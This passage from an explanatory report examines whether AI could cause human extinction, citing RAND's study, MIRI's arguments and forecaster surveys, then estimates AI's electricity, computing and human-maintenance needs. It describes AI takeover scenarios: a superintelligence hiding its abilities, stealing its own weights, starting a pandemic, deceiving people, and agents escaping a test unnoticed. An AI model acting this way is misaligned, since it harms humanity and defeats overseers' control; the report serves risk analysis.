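The amount of heat added also depends on the source of the energy. Fission, fusion and fossil power release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels add much less because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they need land. An AI economy could avoid the limits on both heat and land by moving its machines into space. On Earth, whoever controlled it would have to choose at some point between further growth and a climate people can live in.

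## Why killing everyone is much harder than killing many

A pandemic, a war or a famine could kill billions of people without causing human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon, is one of the few detailed attempts to find out whether AI could kill everyone. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out.

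Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of society did not count as success. They worked out how an AI might kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, three hazards that people often regard as threats to the species.

### What the RAND team found

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland. Burning cities would put less material into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Roughly a billion people would survive even under the highest estimate of famine after a nuclear war.

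The RAND team could not rule out extinction by disease. They thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach those too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as unable to determine whether this was a likely extinction risk.

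Deliberately heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live. The RAND report calls this a true extinction threat, but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

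Someone would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of these gases without being stopped. In 2018, scientists who sample the air around the world reported that someone was producing a banned ozone-destroying gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The scientists took about five years to notice the extra emissions, but these were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. An operation more than ten thousand times as large would be hard to hide.

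The hypothesis held up partly because it included the word "conclusively". A scenario can be a serious danger without being conclusive, and three people's failure to find a sure route to extinction doesn't show that the probability is low. The study is better evidence about the obstacles to extinction.

### Who would be left

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors would be enough for humanity to recover, which is close to the 5,000 that forecasters often use as the threshold for extinction. To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of humanity.

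| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion | A population of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | The world in the late 18th century |
| 99% | 82 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | New York City |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Andorra |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | A small town |

Killing 99.9999 percent of people instead of 99.99 percent would add fewer than a million deaths to a toll of more than eight billion. But those people would be the hardest to kill, because they would have survived whatever killed everyone else.

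Very small groups have recovered before. In 1790 fewer than thirty people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians with them, settled on Pitcairn, an uninhabited Pacific island. Most of the men died violently within a few years, yet by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. But the settlers had a mild climate and good soil, and nobody was trying to wipe them out.

Recovery also depends on where the survivors are. If a disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors, and 95 percent of villages with 500 people would have none. Many survivors would be alone, without the skills or company they needed to farm or raise children. An island the disease never reached would keep its families, boats and gardens. A few such islands could do more for recovery than several hundred thousand scattered individuals.

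Isolation has worked in real pandemics. In November 1918 the New Zealand authorities in Western Samoa let a ship carrying influenza dock, and about a fifth of the population died. Neighbouring American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease. Several Pacific island states kept COVID-19 from spreading until 2022. But a disease that spread for weeks before anyone fell ill might arrive before the harbours closed, and isolated places still need supplies, whose delivery can bring in infection. COVID-19 reached an Antarctic base in December 2020.

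To kill everyone, an attacker would therefore have to find and kill isolated communities one by one after the first disaster. The RAND team thinks that by then so many workers would have died that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down. Human attackers would have a similar problem, and would also have to kill themselves at the end.

The RAND report notes that even a surviving population large enough to recover could die out later, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

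### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

Mass death short of extinction does not require all four. If a terrorist makes a disease with a chatbot's help, the terrorist supplies the aim and does the physical work. A faulty AI nuclear warning system could cause mass death without any aim or concealment. Neither AI would have to keep running once the killing began.

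Some researchers dispute the first requirement even for extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could wipe people out as a side effect of building power stations and factories for its own purposes, giving people no more thought than builders give weeds on a construction site. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from the educational site AISafety.info, says that an AI might have no reason to attack remote communities, but that they could not live on a planet its industry had covered or overheated.

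RAND's three hazards have limits that an expanding industry might not. A disease burns out and a bomb has a blast radius, but factories that build more factories could keep spreading. This argument doesn't require AI to intend to kill people, but it relies even more on the fourth requirement, because the machines would have to run a whole industrial economy after the people were gone.

### An adversary that combines methods

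MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would also object to judging hazards one at a time. According to MIRI, a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could win, and it could prepare many kinds of attack at once, only one of which would need to work. The book tells one such story in detail, but its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, explains that the story is not a prediction and that many different paths lead to the same end. Similarly, anyone who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

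The RAND report partly concedes that no single method would have to kill everyone if several were combined. A pandemic, for instance, would not have to be so lethal if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed.

A disaster that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 82 million alive. Three such disasters in a row would leave only about 8,200, if each hit the survivors as hard as it would have hit everybody else. But people who live through the first because they are far away are also likely to escape the second. If half a million people lived beyond the reach of all three, at least that many would survive. An intelligent attacker could do better than chance by choosing each method to target the people who were left, provided it could still find them and still had working machines.

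Many plans help an attacker less if they share a weakness. If ten independent plans each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent. If all ten needed the same stolen computers, losing those computers would stop them all, and one failed attempt could alert everyone to the other nine.

In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that people could make each of these steps harder. Other capable AI systems might also resist one that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those systems on their side, so the systems might cooperate with each other instead.

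Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing on an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem. By late 2026 the leading companies were testing their models and publishing results, which supports Kraus. But that summer OpenAI's agents had escaped a test, and the company didn't notice at first.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, disputes RAND's starting point. It argues that an AI would take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and could then kill everyone else by any means and over any length of time. As an example of how few deaths can force a surrender, it cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender.

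The example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and stayed for five years. The occupation itself supports the argument better. The Germans used Dutch population records and officials to deport and kill about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. Controlling the country made that killing far easier. Even so, more than half of the roughly 28,000 Jews who went into hiding survived, because neighbours helped them and the occupation ended. An AI with lasting control could keep searching for people in hiding, but it would first have to gain that control and keep its machines running.

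### Estimates of catastrophe and of extinction

Published probabilities of an AI disaster often refer to different events. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, mentions one definition of global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at a tenth of humanity. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), those outcomes could include losses of more than 100 billion dollars or vast damage to democracy or privacy, so an outcome could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

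The Forecasting Research Institute distinguishes catastrophe from extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, some of them specialists in particular dangers and others superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a new panel answered a similar question about catastrophe in May and June 2026, under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow case, and matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

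| Who answered (medians) | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% | – |

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the level of danger, but both groups thought an AI catastrophe would probably not cause human extinction. For all causes together, the experts' median estimates were 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 9 and 1 percent, according to Longterm Wiki.

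The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Since the question combined two outcomes, nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent is for extinction. The paper also describes a public event at Harvard where the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50 percent, but those people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

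Individual statements in 2026 ranged more widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade and Geoffrey Hinton's of 10 to 20 percent for extinction caused by AI. It also gives Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions that Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. It also mentions that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

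*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of AI risk from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. It lists 46 percent for Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board. In 2023, Christiano gave that number as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20 percent.

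Even an AI takeover might leave many people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25 percent of the time, and that otherwise about 35 percent of people would die on average, for an expected death toll of about half of humanity. He thinks an AI with complete control could keep people alive while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight preference for their survival might be enough to save them. One commenter gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even that much. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

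### Why the numbers differ, and whether anyone can check them

People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to specialize in studying it, so a panel of AI risk specialists may start out more worried than equally knowledgeable people in other fields. Specialists may also see dangers that outsiders miss. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which makes them cautious about predicting anything new. That approach works well for elections and wars but gives little guidance about a technology without precedent.

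The two sides of the tournament hardly changed their views after months of argument, although the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning. The institute later had small groups of sceptics and worried experts study the question together. They still disagreed about this century but were much closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would eventually cause a severe population decline, very low well-being or extinction, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might come.

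Estimates of extinction risk can depend more on how a survey asks the question than on who answers it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes one experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Members of the public who were asked for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage gave a few percent. Others saw the odds of rare events, such as a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "one in so many". They typically gave less than one in a million. Few people have a settled view of such small probabilities, so a single-digit percentage may mean little more than that the respondent thinks extinction is unlikely but is worried about it.

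*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and experts about 9 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of danger that assume slow progress. It doesn't show that the high estimates are right, because an AI can become very good at mathematics without becoming any more able to kill everyone.

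A good short-term record may also be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to test this with questions that run to 2030, including how many international health emergencies will each kill at least 10,000 people. The organisers want to know whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views about extinction.

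## How much electricity and computing AI needs

The amount of electricity an AI would need if it tried to outlast humanity depends on whether it had to answer questions, do a day's work or train a successor. Published figures for AI's energy use range from a fraction of a watt-hour to hundreds of terawatt-hours, but most are compatible because they measure different things.

### From one answer to a training run

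A chatbot answer takes very little energy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1 percent. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) calculates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large, well-run services. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gives only 0.05 Wh for a medium-sized model, but that figure leaves out cooling and all of the server except the GPUs.

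AI agents use far more electricity and computing than a simple chatbot. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a simple chatbot exchange takes about a thousand of them. An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and all the earlier text before choosing the next action. After a hundred steps, it has read the earliest text a hundred times.

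For The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather measured eight weeks of his work with the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 instructions led to more than 14,000 runs of the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 percent of those tokens were text the model had already processed. Hausfather assumed that re-reading a token takes a tenth of the energy of reading a new one, because AI companies charge about a tenth as much for it. On that assumption, each instruction used about 150 watt-hours and an average day used about 3 kilowatt-hours, more than two refrigerators use in a day. The daily figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 kilowatt-hours, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much energy its models use per token.

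Couch (2026) had earlier estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a median session with the same tool used 41 Wh. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, mainly because it ran the model more than a hundred times, compared with 24 in Couch's. An "agent task" has no standard size, so an energy figure for one means little without a description of the work.

Training a model uses far more electricity than answering a question. The company xAI reportedly used 0.31 terawatt-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, according to *How much electricity does AI consume?* (Ritchie, 2026). That is as much as about 29,000 American homes use in a year, and enough to produce some 500 billion chatbot answers. The figure leaves out experiments and abandoned models, on which companies use several times as much computing as on the final run.

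| Job | Energy |
|---|---|
| Short answer from a medium-sized model, GPUs only | 0.05 Wh |
| Median chatbot query | 0.31 Wh |
| Answer to a 100-word message, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh |
| Agent task with four to six runs of a reasoning model, GPUs only | 50 Wh |
| Hausfather's median coding session | 600 Wh |
| Hausfather's average day with agents | 3,000 Wh |
| Final training run of Grok 4 | 310 billion Wh |

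### Inside a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Amazon built it for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch estimates data center capacity from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, building permits and counts of chips, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

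The figures cover only the computing equipment. With cooling and electrical losses, New Carlisle as a whole probably needs about 1.2 GW.

According to Epoch AI, the AI chips use about 41 percent of the power in a data center full of recent Nvidia hardware running at its peak. The other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and storage, use 22 percent, and the switches and other machines that connect the servers use 9 percent. The rest, a little over a quarter, goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. So for each watt the AI chips use, the data center uses nearly one and a half watts on everything else.

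A simple formula gives the number of servers a site can run:

number of servers = site power / (overhead × power per server)

Overhead here means the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Suppose a site has a 1 GW supply and an overhead of 1.4. Each server has eight AI chips that draw 1 kW apiece, and it draws about 14 kW in total, including its other parts and its share of the network. The site can then run 1,000,000 kW / (1.4 × 14 kW), or about 51,000 servers, with about 408,000 AI chips. If better cooling cut the overhead to 1.2, the same supply would run nearly 60,000 servers.

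### How many AIs a gigawatt can run

The newest eight-chip servers have just enough fast memory for one copy of a two-terabyte model, such as the trillion-weight example given earlier, so the site holds about 51,000 copies. But each copy can do many jobs at once. Fetching the weights from memory is often the slow part of running a model, so operators group dozens of users' requests and use each weight for all of them before fetching the next.

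The number of agents at work is therefore much larger than the number of copies. Hausfather's 3 kilowatt-hours, spread over an eight-hour day, come to 375 watts. A gigawatt would support that much use by about 2.7 million people at once, or 52 per server. Given the uncertainty in the daily figure, the range is 1.4 to 6.7 million people.

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an AI doing one person's work for eight hours uses about 10 million tokens. Hausfather averaged 57 million a day. At Hausfather's energy per token, an AI using the lower number would draw 66 watts, and a gigawatt would support 15 million such workers. The post's first version assumed 140 million tokens, so all of these figures are rough. They also depend on the site running at full power and doing nothing else.

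A human brain uses about 20 watts, so by these estimates an AI worker needs 3 to 19 times as much power as a brain over the same hours. The gap narrows if the comparison includes the whole body, which uses about 100 watts at rest, and it can reverse if the AI works faster. Hausfather's 600 Wh session used as much energy as a brain does in 30 hours. If such a session replaced a person's 40-hour work week, the AI would have used less energy than that person's brain. A large population of AI agents would need a lot of electricity, but the difference from people is too small for power alone to make such a population impractical.

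### All the AI in the world

Capacity is the power that machines could draw if they all ran at full load, and actual use is always lower. Data centres also do much besides AI, such as storing files, streaming films and running banks, and many alarming figures about AI cover data centres as a whole.

| | AI | All data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 30 GW (end of 2025) | About 120 GW (late 2026) |
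| Average use in 2025 | About 18 GW (155 TWh) | About 55 GW (485 TWh) |
| Share of world electricity in 2025 | About 0.5% | About 1.5% |

The AI capacity figure is from Epoch AI, which multiplied the number of AI chips sold by the maximum power of each, then by 2.5 to allow for everything else in a data centre. The result is close to the peak demand of New York State. The capacity figure for all data centres is an IEA estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). The figures for electricity use are from Ritchie and the IEA.

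AI's average electricity use in 2025 was well below its capacity, partly because chips seldom run at full load. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers in American data centres work at 80 percent of their computing ability when training and only 20 percent when answering users, whose demand rises and falls. The 18 GW is also an average over a year of fast growth, while the 30 GW is the capacity on the year's last day. Some of that capacity was not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 60 to 80 percent of the computing power sold by the end of the year was in operation. The IEA's figure for AI use also leaves out some chips because it covers only sites dedicated to AI.

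Nobody outside the industry knows what most of this electricity is used for. Ritchie calculates that if people sent chatbots 10 billion queries a day, and each used 1 Wh, a generous estimate, the total would be 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 percent of what AI sites used in 2025. Training takes some of the rest. Ritchie thinks the largest part may go to AI that people hardly notice, in search results, advertising, social media feeds and office software. This fits Epoch's estimate that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity. The AI systems that people fear therefore ran on a minority of the world's AI capacity, though OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their shares.

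The total is growing quickly. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the capacity of 93 purpose-built AI sites tracked by the IEA grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW once the sites are complete. The IEA expects all data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 and AI to account for three quarters of the increase. AI sites would then draw about 60 GW on average. Ostrovsky extends recent trends and projects up to 100 GW of demand from AI data centres in the United States alone. The IEA's number is lower partly because the agency expects shortages of chips and electrical equipment to slow construction.

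### One server or one laptop

A single copy of a leading model does not need a data centre. In the example above, it needed one server drawing 14 kilowatts, or about 20 with cooling. That is as much power as ten kettles use, and a generator that fits on a trailer can supply it.

The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so most people who want to run a capable model on their own machine have to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, including DeepSeek's, are Chinese. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on average, and a year later the best open-weight models were still only some months behind. On the virology test described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than OpenAI's best model of early 2025 but worse than OpenAI's best model of November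 2026.

Laptops can run only much smaller models. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model with about 20 billion weights, most of them stored in about half a byte each, so it fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well on common tests as o3-mini, which the company had launched that January. A laptop draws about 50 watts, which one rooftop solar panel with a battery can supply on average over day and night.

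Desktop computers can run more capable models. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on one high-end gaming card, which draws nearly 600 watts, matched the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. If that gap has held, such a card can now run models that match the leading ones of late 2025 or early 2026. Test scores probably overstate small models' abilities, though. Small models store fewer facts and are more likely to lose track during long tasks, where large models have improved most.

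Running a model at home doesn't save energy. If a laptop drawing 50 watts produces 20 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds and uses about 0.35 Wh. That is slightly more than the median query uses in a data centre, because the laptop serves only one person at a time, and the answer is worse.

AI's need for electricity is an even weaker safeguard against misuse than it first looks. Someone who wants advice from a capable model can get it from equipment that uses less power than a hairdryer, without anyone else having to keep a data centre running. A rogue AI would still need large data centres to run millions of copies of itself.

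### Bigger sites and thriftier machines

Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Over a year, that means about 2.3 times as much power and 3.3 times as much computing. Computing has grown faster than power because better chips let AI hardware do about 40 percent more work per watt each year.

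Better software saves even more energy. The IEA cites research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability has halved about every eight months. Together with better chips, this cuts the energy needed to train a model of a given ability by about three quarters each year. If both trends hold, a company could match Grok 4's final training run with under 20 gigawatt-hours in 2027 and about 5 in 2028, down from 310 in 2025. These projections are rough because the software trend comes from older models and the leading companies now keep their methods secret. The energy needed to use a model has fallen even faster. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates that it has recently dropped at least tenfold a year for a given task, and Google reported a 33-fold drop in one year for its median text query.

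Efficiency gains have not reduced AI's total electricity use, because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. AI sites used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Hausfather's eight weeks of work would have taken about 950 kilowatt-hours on hardware from 2020 instead of 170, and Hausfather might not have done it if it had needed that much electricity. Total energy use also depends on the mix of tasks. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that it can more than double if only a tenth of requests need long reasoning.

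The best data centres can save little more electricity through better cooling and power delivery. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that companies once saved a great deal by moving from wasteful server rooms to modern data centres, but the big AI developers started in modern ones. The best sites already use only 1.1 or 1.2 times the power their computing equipment needs. Eliminating the overhead entirely would save a site at 1.2 only 17 percent of its power. Chips and models could still become much more efficient, and Oviedo and colleagues think recent improvements in them could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20.

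The most capable AI needs larger and larger sites, which are hard to hide. But the computing needed for any particular level of ability falls every year, so if a model able to help with a biological weapon needs a large data centre today, a few servers may be enough several years later.

### Training in several places at once

Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power station can produce about 7 GW, while training a leading model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade. A company could spread such a training run across several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the weights on different data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated, average them, and all continue from the same new weights.

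Exchanging a trillion weights at two bytes each means sending 16 trillion bits, which would take less than two seconds over a link that carried 10 trillion bits a second. If the chips worked for a minute between exchanges, the sites would lose only a few percent of their time. The sites could also exchange weights less often, but their copies of the model would then drift further apart, and the model might learn less well.

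Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run split among twelve sites spread across thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, less than New Carlisle has now. Epoch expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split training this way, because one large site is simpler to run. Splitting the work would make training less vulnerable to a local blackout, because if one site lost power, the other eleven could continue with about 8 percent less total computing, provided the engineers had planned for it.

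### Power to grow and power to keep going

A shortage of electricity could slow the growth of AI without shutting down any existing AI. Headlines about AI running out of power are almost always about growth, and experts disagree about how important electricity is to that growth.

Long waits for grid connections and equipment are the main reason to think electricity supply matters a great deal. According to the IEA, a new site can wait five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had requested over 230 GW of connections, compared with a record demand of 85 GW on the state's grid. Many of those projects will not be built, since developers often apply for connections they may never use. But the IEA's newer outlook finds that planned data centres in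 Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Tom's Hardware concludes that grids, not AI chips, are the bottleneck.

Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up, mainly because electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of building one at about 30 billion dollars per gigawatt. At 80 dollars a megawatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about 700 million dollars a year, or 3.5 billion over five years. A company could pay double for electricity and increase its total spending over that period by only about a tenth. Companies therefore have a strong reason to buy their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. xAI got a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days this way.

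Data centres could also use the grid when it has power to spare. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could meet 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, with all the cuts made at times of peak demand. That cut is equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky admits that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

Even companies with enough money have to wait for gas turbines to be built. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA calculates that a site generating its own power from gas has to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it would otherwise need, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, which would help but falls well short of the growth companies want.

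So far the evidence supports Epoch's view, at least for the richest companies. The large American sites it tracked were taking 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, much less than the longest waits for a grid connection. Chips may run short before power does. The IEA reports that factories can make only enough high-speed memory for about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Grid delays are more likely to determine where companies build and how much they pay than to stop them from building. But a delay of a few years could matter a great deal to people who want more time to make AI safe.

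Running an existing model takes far less. Suppose a disaster cut off 99 percent of the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025. The remaining 300 megawatts could power about 15,000 eight-chip servers and, at Hausfather's rate of use, 800,000 agents. With fast enough connections, those servers could repeat Grok 4's final training run in about six weeks. A single server would need only a 20-kilowatt diesel generator and about 150 litres of fuel a day, but somebody would have to deliver the fuel and replace worn-out parts.

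## The people who keep AI running, and whether machines could replace them

AI's chips and electricity depend on many people, from the technicians who replace failed servers to the miners who dig the quartz used to make new ones. AI systems could run for years without some of these people, but for only a few hours without others. A power station may need attention before the end of a shift, whereas existing models would keep running if the world's chip factories closed tomorrow.

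### From the server room to the mine

The table follows the supply chain backwards from a running model.

| Step | What people do there |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Replace failed chips, cables and power supplies |
| Cooling | Clean filters, treat water, fix leaks, replace pumps and fans |
| Backup power | Test batteries and generators, change the oil, refill diesel tanks |
| Electricity grid | Match supply to demand, repair lines, restart power stations after a fault |
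| Fuel | Dig coal, run gas wells and pipelines, refuel reactors |
| Spare parts | Operate machine tools and deliver what they make |
| Chip factories | Install, adjust and repair the machines that make chips |
| Mines and refineries | Extract quartz, copper and rare metals, and purify them |

Software already does some of the repair work. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a program that finds faulty servers, takes them out of service and tries to restart them. If that fails, the supplier has to step in, and the repaired server must run under heavy load for at least two hours before it goes back to work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 faults in 55 days. Ten were of kinds that engineers normally clear by restarting a program, resetting a chip or rebooting a server. An AI system with the right access could do all of that, but it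 couldn't replace a broken cable or a leaking pipe.

Small faults can last a long time if nobody is watching. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. One memory fault continued for 17 days because no monitoring system had triggered a reset.

Further back, the supply chain depends on a few specialised companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous study of the chain, rates two German suppliers of ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, as greater risks than TSMC because nobody else can make their components. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, but all three depend on TSMC for packaging, the step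 that joins the memory to the processor. Globaia has mapped 109 stages of the chain in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

Even ordinary spare parts take skilled people to make. Saville (2026) traces the hardware in AI data centres back to computer-controlled machine tools and warns that the supply of people to operate them is running out. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) includes the roughly 600 undersea cable systems that carry about 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. Crews on special ships repair these cables well over a hundred times a year.

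Stockpiles protect AI from short interruptions at the start of its supply chain. Much of the world's purest quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and chipmakers rely on it for the crucibles used to melt silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024. Production resumed about two weeks later, and no worldwide chip shortage followed.

### How long the chips would last

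Supercomputers are typically used for five to seven years, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). A post by the research group AI Impacts about AI's dependence on people gives the same range for GPUs. But companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI system that could not get new chips would have a strong reason to keep using the old ones.

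Failure rates are a better guide to how long it could do so. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72. The market research firm TrendForce cites a calculation that about 9 percent of GPUs would fail each year at that rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5 percent a month. The supplier had to repair many of those failures.

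If each rate stayed constant and nobody repaired anything, this much of the hardware would still work:

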